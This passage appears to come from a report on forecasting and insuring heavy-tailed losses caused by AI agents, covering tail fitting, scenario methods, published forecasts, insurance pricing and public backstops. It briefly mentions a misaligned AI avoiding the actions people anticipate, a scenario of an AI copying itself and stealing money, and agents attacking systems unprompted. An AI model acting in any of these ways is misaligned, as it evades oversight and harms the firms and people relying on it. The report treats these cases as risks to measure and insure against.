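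Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, object to forecasting a heavy-tailed quantity with a single number. They treat quantities with a tail exponent (alpha) of 2.5 or below as unforecastable in practice, even though the mean is finite whenever alpha is above 1. They calculate that at an alpha of about 1.13, an average would need 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. But their objection is to forecasting averages, and they accept that analysts can estimate tail exponents fairly quickly and extrapolate from them, as the worked example does.

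*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) also criticises threshold forecasts, because they ignore how far a loss goes past the threshold. Under a power law with alpha above 1, losses above a threshold average alpha/(alpha − 1) times that threshold. Incidents above $100 million would average $300 million if alpha were 1.5 and $1.1 billion if it were 1.1. Someone who correctly forecast the chance of passing $100 million could still badly underestimate the cost.

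Using several thresholds partly answers this objection. With alpha at 1, the expected numbers of incidents above $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002 a year. Counting each incident at the highest threshold it passed gives an expected loss of at least $56 million a year, compared with at least $20 million using the $100 million threshold alone. Taleb's point still applies above $10 billion, where the forecast gives no information about size.

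### Extrapolating a fitted tail

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, made this kind of extrapolation using 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They asked how likely it was that at least one would kill as many people as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001. They excluded that attack, so the largest remaining one had killed about 500 people. Then they repeatedly resampled the remaining attacks, fitted a curve each time, and averaged the probabilities.

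A power law starting at ten deaths, with an alpha of 1.4, gave a 30 percent chance of such an attack. Letting the threshold vary raised the estimate to 35 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 18 to 67 percent. A stretched exponential gave 19 percent and a lognormal 11 percent. Statistical tests did not establish which of the three curves fit best, but the chance was far from negligible under all of them.

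The forecast for the next decade depended even more on the number of attacks. At 400 deadly attacks a year, the three curves gave a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack that large. The chance rose to 19 to 46 percent at 2,000 attacks a year and 64 to 94 percent at 10,000. A forecast of AI agent incidents would have the same problem, because nobody knows how fast the use of agents will grow.

Clauset and Woodard also assumed that the underlying process would stay roughly the same. A published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points out that a forecast made in 1864 from past data alone would have predicted no assassinations of US presidents in the next 40 years, but there were three. It adds that terrorist attacks cluster, since one can set off others. For the same average number of large events, clustering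 would make the chance of at least one lower than the formula implies, but several in quick succession more likely.

When there is no record to extrapolate, forecasters can use data from a similar process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with the losses from such a process, such as older warehouse robots, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose that probability at first, and analysts revise it as data arrive. However, ordinary incidents may provide little evidence about extreme ones, so the first guess could determine the forecast for years.

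### Estimating first failures and propagation separately

The second method estimates how often incidents occur and how likely each one is to spread. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models each incident as having a probability s of disrupting a service that many firms share. With 200 incidents a year and s at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one such disruption in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent.

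Unlike a fit to past losses, this method can use evidence from near misses and tests of barriers. But s is hard to measure when it is small. If none of the first 200 incidents spread, s could still be as high as 1.5 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent interval. The chance of a shared loss in the following year could therefore range from almost zero to 95 percent.

The difficulty remains even if we model the spread in more detail. Suppose each affected firm loses $1 million, so a $100 million incident requires 100 failures. In the branching process described earlier, 200 first failures a year would produce 3.4 such incidents a year if the propagation rate, r, were 0.9, but fewer than one every five million years if r were 0.5. A common-mode failure could also affect 100 firms at once even if r were zero, so the forecast needs a separate estimate for such failures.

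### Building scenarios with probabilities

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating the risk of events that have never happened. One group writes a detailed scenario. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate its annual probability and its cost. An agency combines their estimates with data on real events, publishes the result, and commissions another scenario.

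Their model for this is a US Treasury exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind direction. An equally detailed agent scenario might specify the type of firm, the accounts an agent could access, the error it made, and how long staff took to notice.

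If the underwriters gave such a scenario a 1 percent annual chance and a cost of $2 billion, it would add $20 million to the expected yearly loss and 0.01 to the expected number of incidents above $100 million. If the fitted tail had an alpha of 1.5, this scenario would more than double the forecast.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should help keep a vivid story from getting an inflated probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Whether it is better depends on how large the bias is. If the true chance in the example were 0.1 percent, ignoring the scenario would understate the yearly loss by $2 million, but including it at 1 percent would overstate the loss by $18 million.

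The method has other weaknesses. Overlapping scenarios could lead to double-counting, and nobody can check the estimates until an incident happens. The mathematical model assumes a finite average loss, which excludes a power law with no upper limit and an alpha of 1 or below. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI might avoid actions people have anticipated, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

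*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates losses for published AI scenarios, such as $3 billion for a system that copies itself and steals money. It gives no probabilities, so these estimates are not forecasts, and we cannot calculate expected losses from them.

### Dragon kings

The strongest reason to distrust a fitted tail is that the largest events may have a different cause from the rest. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) calls such events dragon kings. In one of its examples, small cracks in a material under stress release energy in amounts that follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than any of them.

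The stock market is another example. The Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in one day about once every four years, or on about 1 trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in four million years. Crashes of that size have happened repeatedly around the world, because one fall can help cause the next.

*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a simulated market in which many traders hold the same strategy because there are more traders than strategies. When that strategy starts to succeed, they all buy or sell at once, and the price moves far more than usual. AI agents that run on the same model could similarly act together.

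Suppose ordinary incidents in the worked example have an alpha of 1.5. Adding a 5 percent annual chance of a $5 billion failure at a shared provider raises the expected number of incidents above $100 million from 0.006 to 0.056 a year, about nine times as many. Ten years of data would have a 60 percent chance of containing no such failure, and a curve fitted to data without one would miss most of the risk.

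An event that looks like a dragon king may still belong to the same distribution as the rest. Under a power law, the largest event is more than k times the second largest with probability k^(−alpha). If alpha is 1, the largest is more than five times the second largest in one data set out of five. The September 2001 attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest in the data, yet Clauset and Woodard found no statistical reason to call it an outlier. Sornette and Ouillon themselves call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

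Sornette argues that dragon kings are partly predictable because their causes produce warning signs. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he cites his group's advance warnings of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares. These successes are weak evidence without the number of false alarms. It would still be useful to track how many firms' agents rely on the same model, since that affects the size of a shared failure whether or not anyone can predict when it will happen.

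### Published forecasts of large losses

Several groups have published forecasts of severe AI failures, though most of these forecasts cover more than agents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (mid-2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 70 percent.

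An expert panel in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* was more pessimistic. The panel, which had 272 members according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 on current trends. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the other survey's lower figure for 2050, unless the risks overlap heavily or the panel mostly had intangible harms in mind.

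In the Metaculus forecasting question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 135 forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. In a second Metaculus question, 36 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by the same deadline. By October 2025, the forecasts had risen to 80 and 40 percent.

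These pairs of forecasts imply an extremely heavy tail. The earlier pair corresponds to 1.39 and 0.29 expected events, which gives an alpha of about 0.3 if the events qualified by cost and about 0.7 if they qualified by deaths. If alpha for cost were 1, the chance of a $200 billion event would be 0.7 percent. The forecasters may expect dragon kings, but they may also have lowered their probabilities too little for the larger event size. Different people also answered the two questions.

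The two criteria in the larger question also set very different thresholds. A market described in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* counts each death as $10 million. At that rate, 1,000 deaths would equal $10 billion, a twentieth of the damage criterion.

In May 2026, Mantic's market *Will there be an AI loss of control* showed a 25 percent chance of a loss-of-control incident above $100 million during 2026. The worked example uses the same threshold and gives 18 percent at an alpha of 1, but the two figures are similar only by coincidence, since the example's 200 incidents a year are invented. The market also used play money and had few traders.

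Few of these forecasts have reached their resolution dates. An early question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was about an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen, but that is almost no evidence of their skill. Forecasts for smaller losses would be much easier to test. In the worked example, there would be about 32 incidents above $1 million in a single year if alpha were 0.8, 20 if it were 1, and 6 if it were 1.5.

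## Insuring losses caused by AI agents

A company that uses AI agents can pay an insurer a fixed premium to take on some of the risk of a large loss. To set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how often losses of each size will happen, so the premium, like a forecast, depends on the uncertain tail of the loss distribution. Most policies cover only one layer of a loss, such as the $9 million above a $1 million deductible.

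### How an insurer prices a layer

To calculate the expected payment, the insurer can divide the layer into thin slices. It pays for a slice only if the loss is large enough to reach it, so the expected cost of a slice is its width multiplied by the probability of exceeding that size. Adding up the slices of a layer from a to b gives

expected payment per incident = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from x = a to x = b.

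Suppose losses follow a power law and we measure them in units of the threshold. When alpha is 1, the expected payment per incident for a layer covering losses from a to b is the natural logarithm of b/a. The layer from 10 to 100 costs about 2.3 thresholds per incident, and so does the layer from 100 to 1,000. The upper layer is ten times as wide, but losses are a tenth as likely to reach the corresponding point in it. For any alpha, if the top of each layer is ten times its bottom, each layer costs 10^(1 − alpha) times as much as the one below it.

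| Layer, in multiples of the threshold | Alpha = 0.8 | Alpha = 1 | Alpha = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 100 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.14 |

The forecasting example had 200 incidents a year above a threshold of $100,000. With alpha at 1, expected claims would be $46 million a year for the layer from $1 million to $10 million, and the same for the layer from $10 million to $100 million. With alpha at 1.5, they would be $8.6 million and $2.7 million.

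The upper layer is riskier to insure even when the expected claims are equal. At an alpha of 1, about 20 incidents a year reach the lower layer, but only two reach the upper one, which has no claims in about one year in seven. The standard deviation of yearly claims is about $16 million for the lower layer and $52 million for the upper one. An insurer would normally charge extra for that volatility.

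### What limits, reinsurance and capital do

A policy limit, the most an insurer will pay, makes the expected payment finite whatever alpha is. It also keeps the insurer from covering the largest losses, where its estimates are least reliable. With 50 recorded incidents and a fitted alpha of 1, the true alpha could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.28. Expected yearly claims would then be between $34 million and $65 million for the layer from $100,000 to $1 million, and between $9 million and $235 million for the layer from $10 million to $100 million. The customer still bears the risk of losses above the limit.

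Insurers can also buy insurance for their own upper layers from a reinsurer, which spreads the risk across many insurers. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues. But a reinsurer has no better information about alpha than an insurer does, so it may charge a high price or refuse the risk.

Capital is the money an insurer holds to pay claims beyond those it expects. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically want insurers to hold enough to survive a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of happening in a year. If one insurer covered every incident in the example without a limit, a single incident with that probability would cost it about $117 million at an alpha of 1.5, $4 billion at 1 and $57 billion at 0.8.

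Holding capital is expensive. If investors wanted an extra 10 percent a year for putting $4 billion at risk, yearly premiums would rise by $400 million, almost twice the expected claims on losses up to $4 billion. Premiums for a heavy-tailed risk can therefore be several times the average loss even if nobody is overcharging.

### Heavy tails and shared failures

Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by pooling many customers. If losses are independent and have a finite variance, a hundred times as many customers make the average loss ten times as predictable. With an alpha of 1.5 and no policy limit, they make it only about 4.6 times as predictable, and with an alpha of 1 they make it no more predictable. Policy limits fix this because capped payments have a finite variance. Trout and colleagues warn that each new policy adds catastrophe risk faster than premium when the tail is heavy enough.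 If losses are independent, this is true only of policies with no limit or a very high one.

A shared failure is a different problem, and individual policy limits do not solve it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, consider a model fault that can strike every customer in the same year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average payment approaches

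q(1 − q)(m_shared − m_ordinary)²

- **q** is the probability that the shared fault happens during the year.
- **1 − q** is the probability that it does not. The product q(1 − q) is the variance of a yes-or-no event.
- **m_shared** is the average payment per customer in a year with the fault.
- **m_ordinary** is the average payment per customer in a year without it.

The number of customers does not appear in the formula. Pooling averages out the differences between customers but not the fault, which affects either all of them or none. The result assumes that losses are otherwise independent and have a finite variance.

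Suppose the yearly chance q of a shared fault is 1 percent, and a fault raises the average payment per customer from $1,000 to $100,000. The average payment then has an expected value of $1,990 and a standard deviation of about $9,850, whether the insurer has ten thousand customers or ten million. With ten thousand customers, a fault would cost the insurer $1 billion, or about 50 years of premiums at the break-even price. Individual losses need not have a heavy tail for this to happen, because every customer could lose exactly $100,000, much as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed each affected machine in the same way.

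Spreading customers across model providers helps a little. If three equally popular providers had independent faults, the standard deviation would fall to about $5,700. Spreading customers across regions or industries would not help if they all used the same model. FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the same difficulty in cyber insurance. A home insurer can cover both Ohio and Florida knowing that one hurricane won't hit both, but a software fault can reach customers anywhere.

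The wording of a policy also affects how much an insurer pays for a shared fault. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $10 million per event, and a faulty model causes 200 errors that cost one customer $100,000 each. The insurer pays nothing if each error counts as a separate event, but $10 million if they all count as one. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify whether similar errors with one cause count as a single loss.

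### Pricing from an agent's action logs

Xu and colleagues propose setting prices from a log of what an agent did, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a bank. Their software turns each log into an expected claim in three steps:

1. It sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money.
2. It scores each action by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. An action that only reads data scores zero.
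3. It combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit.

The method was tested on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer and on logs of 1,000 real coding tasks. In the simulation, a flat price for everyone using the same product was wrong by $17,700 per task on average, while the price based on logs was wrong by $569. The flat price overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial customers by as much as $55,000. These errors could lead to what economists call adverse selection. If the overcharged customers left, the insurer would have to raise its price for the riskier ones who remained, which could drive out more customers.

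The drop in pricing error is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the losses are real. Fixed rules calculate the "true" losses from the same kinds of information used to set the log-based price, so a small error mostly shows that the pricing matches those rules. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say that this does not validate the dollar amounts, which they scaled using 31 public cases. The risk scores alone were only modestly useful, with an AUROC of 0.637 on 5,000 real coding logs (0.5 is no better than guessing).

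The experiment also found that better pricing left the worst losses unchanged, while reviewing risky tasks reduced them. Sending a task for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses on the real logs by 72 percent, again measured in simulated dollars. This approach reviewed 18.8 percent of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to check 51.3 percent to achieve the same protection.

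Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer had to add a charge for extreme losses to stay solvent. It counted as solvent if one period's premiums covered its claims and administrative costs. The heaviest charge tested raised its solvency rate from 4.5 to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought cover. A real insurer should survive more often, because the simulated one had no reinsurance or outside capital.

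Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. An insurer can compare thousands of logs from agents that process refunds, but it has no comparable history for an agent that is allowed to do anything its user asks. Even for a defined job, past logs may be little help in predicting a fault introduced by the next model update.

### Insuring agents without a long loss record

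*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, proposes a broader system for collecting data, writing contracts and monitoring customers. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. Its many co-authors, some from insurers and AI companies, do not necessarily endorse every claim.

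Public incident records rarely include losses in dollars, so the report recommends that insurers pool their confidential claims. Insurers could also estimate losses from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, since a leaked customer list may cost about the same whether an employee or an agent leaked it. These estimates should be better for ordinary losses than for extreme ones, because an agent can repeat an error far more often than an employee before anyone notices.

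Malpractice insurance for anaesthetists is the report's most encouraging precedent for pooling claims. Insurers and doctors began analysing claims together and promoting safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent. The fall in the worst claims suggests that pooled data can help reduce extreme losses as well as measure them, although equipment and training may also have improved for other reasons.

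Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of a loss by testing each customer's agents under realistic conditions, because claims data go out of date as models change. They would estimate the largest possible loss by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. If an agent never makes an unauthorised payment under sustained attack, they treat its loss distribution as having a shorter tail. But red teaming can miss severe failures, so a hard limit on payments is better evidence of a maximum loss.

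The report's pricing formula multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and the customer's usage, then adjusts for the system, the industry and the risk of shared failures. If incident costs have a heavy tail, their average is unstable unless a policy limit caps them. The formula therefore suits a policy with a $10 million limit better than one with a limit in the billions. The authors think the market could offer large companies policies of the larger size by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

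The adjustment for shared failures is the hardest to estimate. Three companies supply over 80 percent of the foundation models that businesses use, and three provide about 60 percent of cloud computing. Many developers keep a backup model from another provider, which helps if the first model goes offline but helps less if it stays online and makes errors that nobody notices. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on each provider. They want insurers to map these dependencies and estimate the losses from specific disasters, including those expected once in 100 or 250 years.

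One recommendation is to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the model provider. To enforce this, an insurer would need to be able to tell from logs whether a loss came from a faulty model or the customer's own mistake. Customers would also have no cover for the kind of failure that could affect all of them at once.

### Exclusions and AI policies in late 2026

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from March 2026 that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent" coverage, meaning policies that do not mention AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. They sorted the threats into those that insurers explicitly cover, those they may cover silently, those they exclude, and those that conventional private insurance cannot handle.

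Insurers have started to remove silent coverage. Since January 2026, new standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests.

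Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could void the cover. Other insurers still cover AI losses under existing policies but cap the payout at a small fraction of the usual limit.

A few insurers explicitly cover losses caused by AI. CFC added this cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool it evaluated. Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. In the worked example with an alpha of 1, about four incidents a decade would cost more than $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover.

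The July 2026 break-in and similar disclosures by other AI developers exposed gaps in cyber insurance policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. Open questions include whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as an attacker under a policy written for human hackers, and who is liable for the damage. AI-specific policies do not fully fill the gaps, because many focus on poor model performance, false output and copyright claims, while cyber policies also cover business interruption and system recovery.

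Insurance brokers have resisted broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, as saying in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. The small number of claims so far could mean that agent losses are small, or that lawsuits are slow or customers are uninsured. In any of these cases, it is weak evidence about the tail of the loss distribution.

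### Why AI does badly on a standard test of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. According to Allen, the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three. In his detailed discussion, Allen names these as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the difference between what customers and insurers know, but in his summary he lists the frequency of losses instead of the average loss.

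Allen argues that the average loss is unstable, listing cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. He presents them all as cases of a system confidently producing false content, but the copyright settlement was not about false content, and another case was a deepfake fraud by criminals. The list shows that AI can be involved in losses of very different sizes, but an insurer could not use it to estimate alpha for agents.

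Allen argues that without insurance, many companies will treat AI projects as if they were illegal. The evidence for this is mixed. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption for fear of errors, and over 90 percent wanted cover tailored to generative AI. Yet business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. That growth came before most exclusions took effect, so it doesn't show how companies will respond to them. More than two-thirds of those surveyed said they would pay at least 10 percent more for AI cover, but that might fall far short of the cost of insuring heavy-tailed losses.

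### The case for a public backstop

A government backstop pays for losses above what private insurers can cover. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. They warn that a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy trillions if insurers suddenly withdrew. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes this as a scenario, not a forecast. Insurers similarly restricted terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001 cost them more than $40 billion.

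One model is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion or so, and the government is responsible for the rest. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm even if they had not been negligent, and victims could not sue anyone else in the supply chain. The law would cap the developers' liability and require them to insure it.

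Such rules would make it clearer whom to insure and for how much, and would stop developers from taking risks whose damages they could never pay for. The history of nuclear insurance suggests that insurers can estimate the frequency of some rare events from little data. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

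The comparison with AI has weaknesses. The insurers estimated how often serious incidents happen, but a layer's price also depends on how large the worst ones become. Nuclear insurers could inspect a limited number of reactors that changed slowly, whereas developers may update a model several times a year. The industry layer would also be harder to share, because only a few companies build the most widely used models. If one faulty model caused the disaster, its developer might be unable to pay its share when the others had to pay theirs.

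Allen proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that affect many AI users at once. He also wants the government to coordinate incident data and to create a qualification scheme like the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology. An AI version could reward companies for meeting a recognised safety standard. But a weak standard could protect companies from lawsuits without making their agents much safer, and even a good one could soon be out of date.

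Allen compares the backstop to Price-Anderson and the federal terrorism insurance programme, but the two share costs differently. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that under the terrorism programme, the government shares extreme losses with insurers and can recover money afterwards through surcharges. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking, while Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. They would want any AI backstop to include security requirements, disclosure or payments from the companies it protects.

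The terrorism programme may also be a poor fit for software failures. FDD (2026) argues that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme. The government would pay only after total losses passed a set level, and insurers would keep a share of the cost. The government's liability would be capped, and it could recover its payments. An AI programme with the same features could cover a fault that caused moderate losses at thousands of firms, even if no single firm had a catastrophic loss.

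Legal scholars disagree about whether wider insurance would make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risk in ways that reduce it. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that insurers profit when their customers have fewer losses and that lower risk lets them sell cheaper policies. Insurers have less incentive to prevent losses above their coverage limits. If the government pays for the worst disasters, insurers gain little by preventing them unless the law requires them to pay part of the cost.

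The government would also have to decide what to charge for a backstop. In the worked example, covering the part of any single loss between $10 billion and $100 billion would have an expected cost of $46 million a year if alpha were 1, but only about $86,000 if it were 1.5. If the government based its charge on the lower figure and alpha were really 1, it would be providing a large hidden subsidy. It could go decades without a claim and not notice the mistake, because even with alpha at 1, a loss above $10 billion would happen only about once every 500 years.
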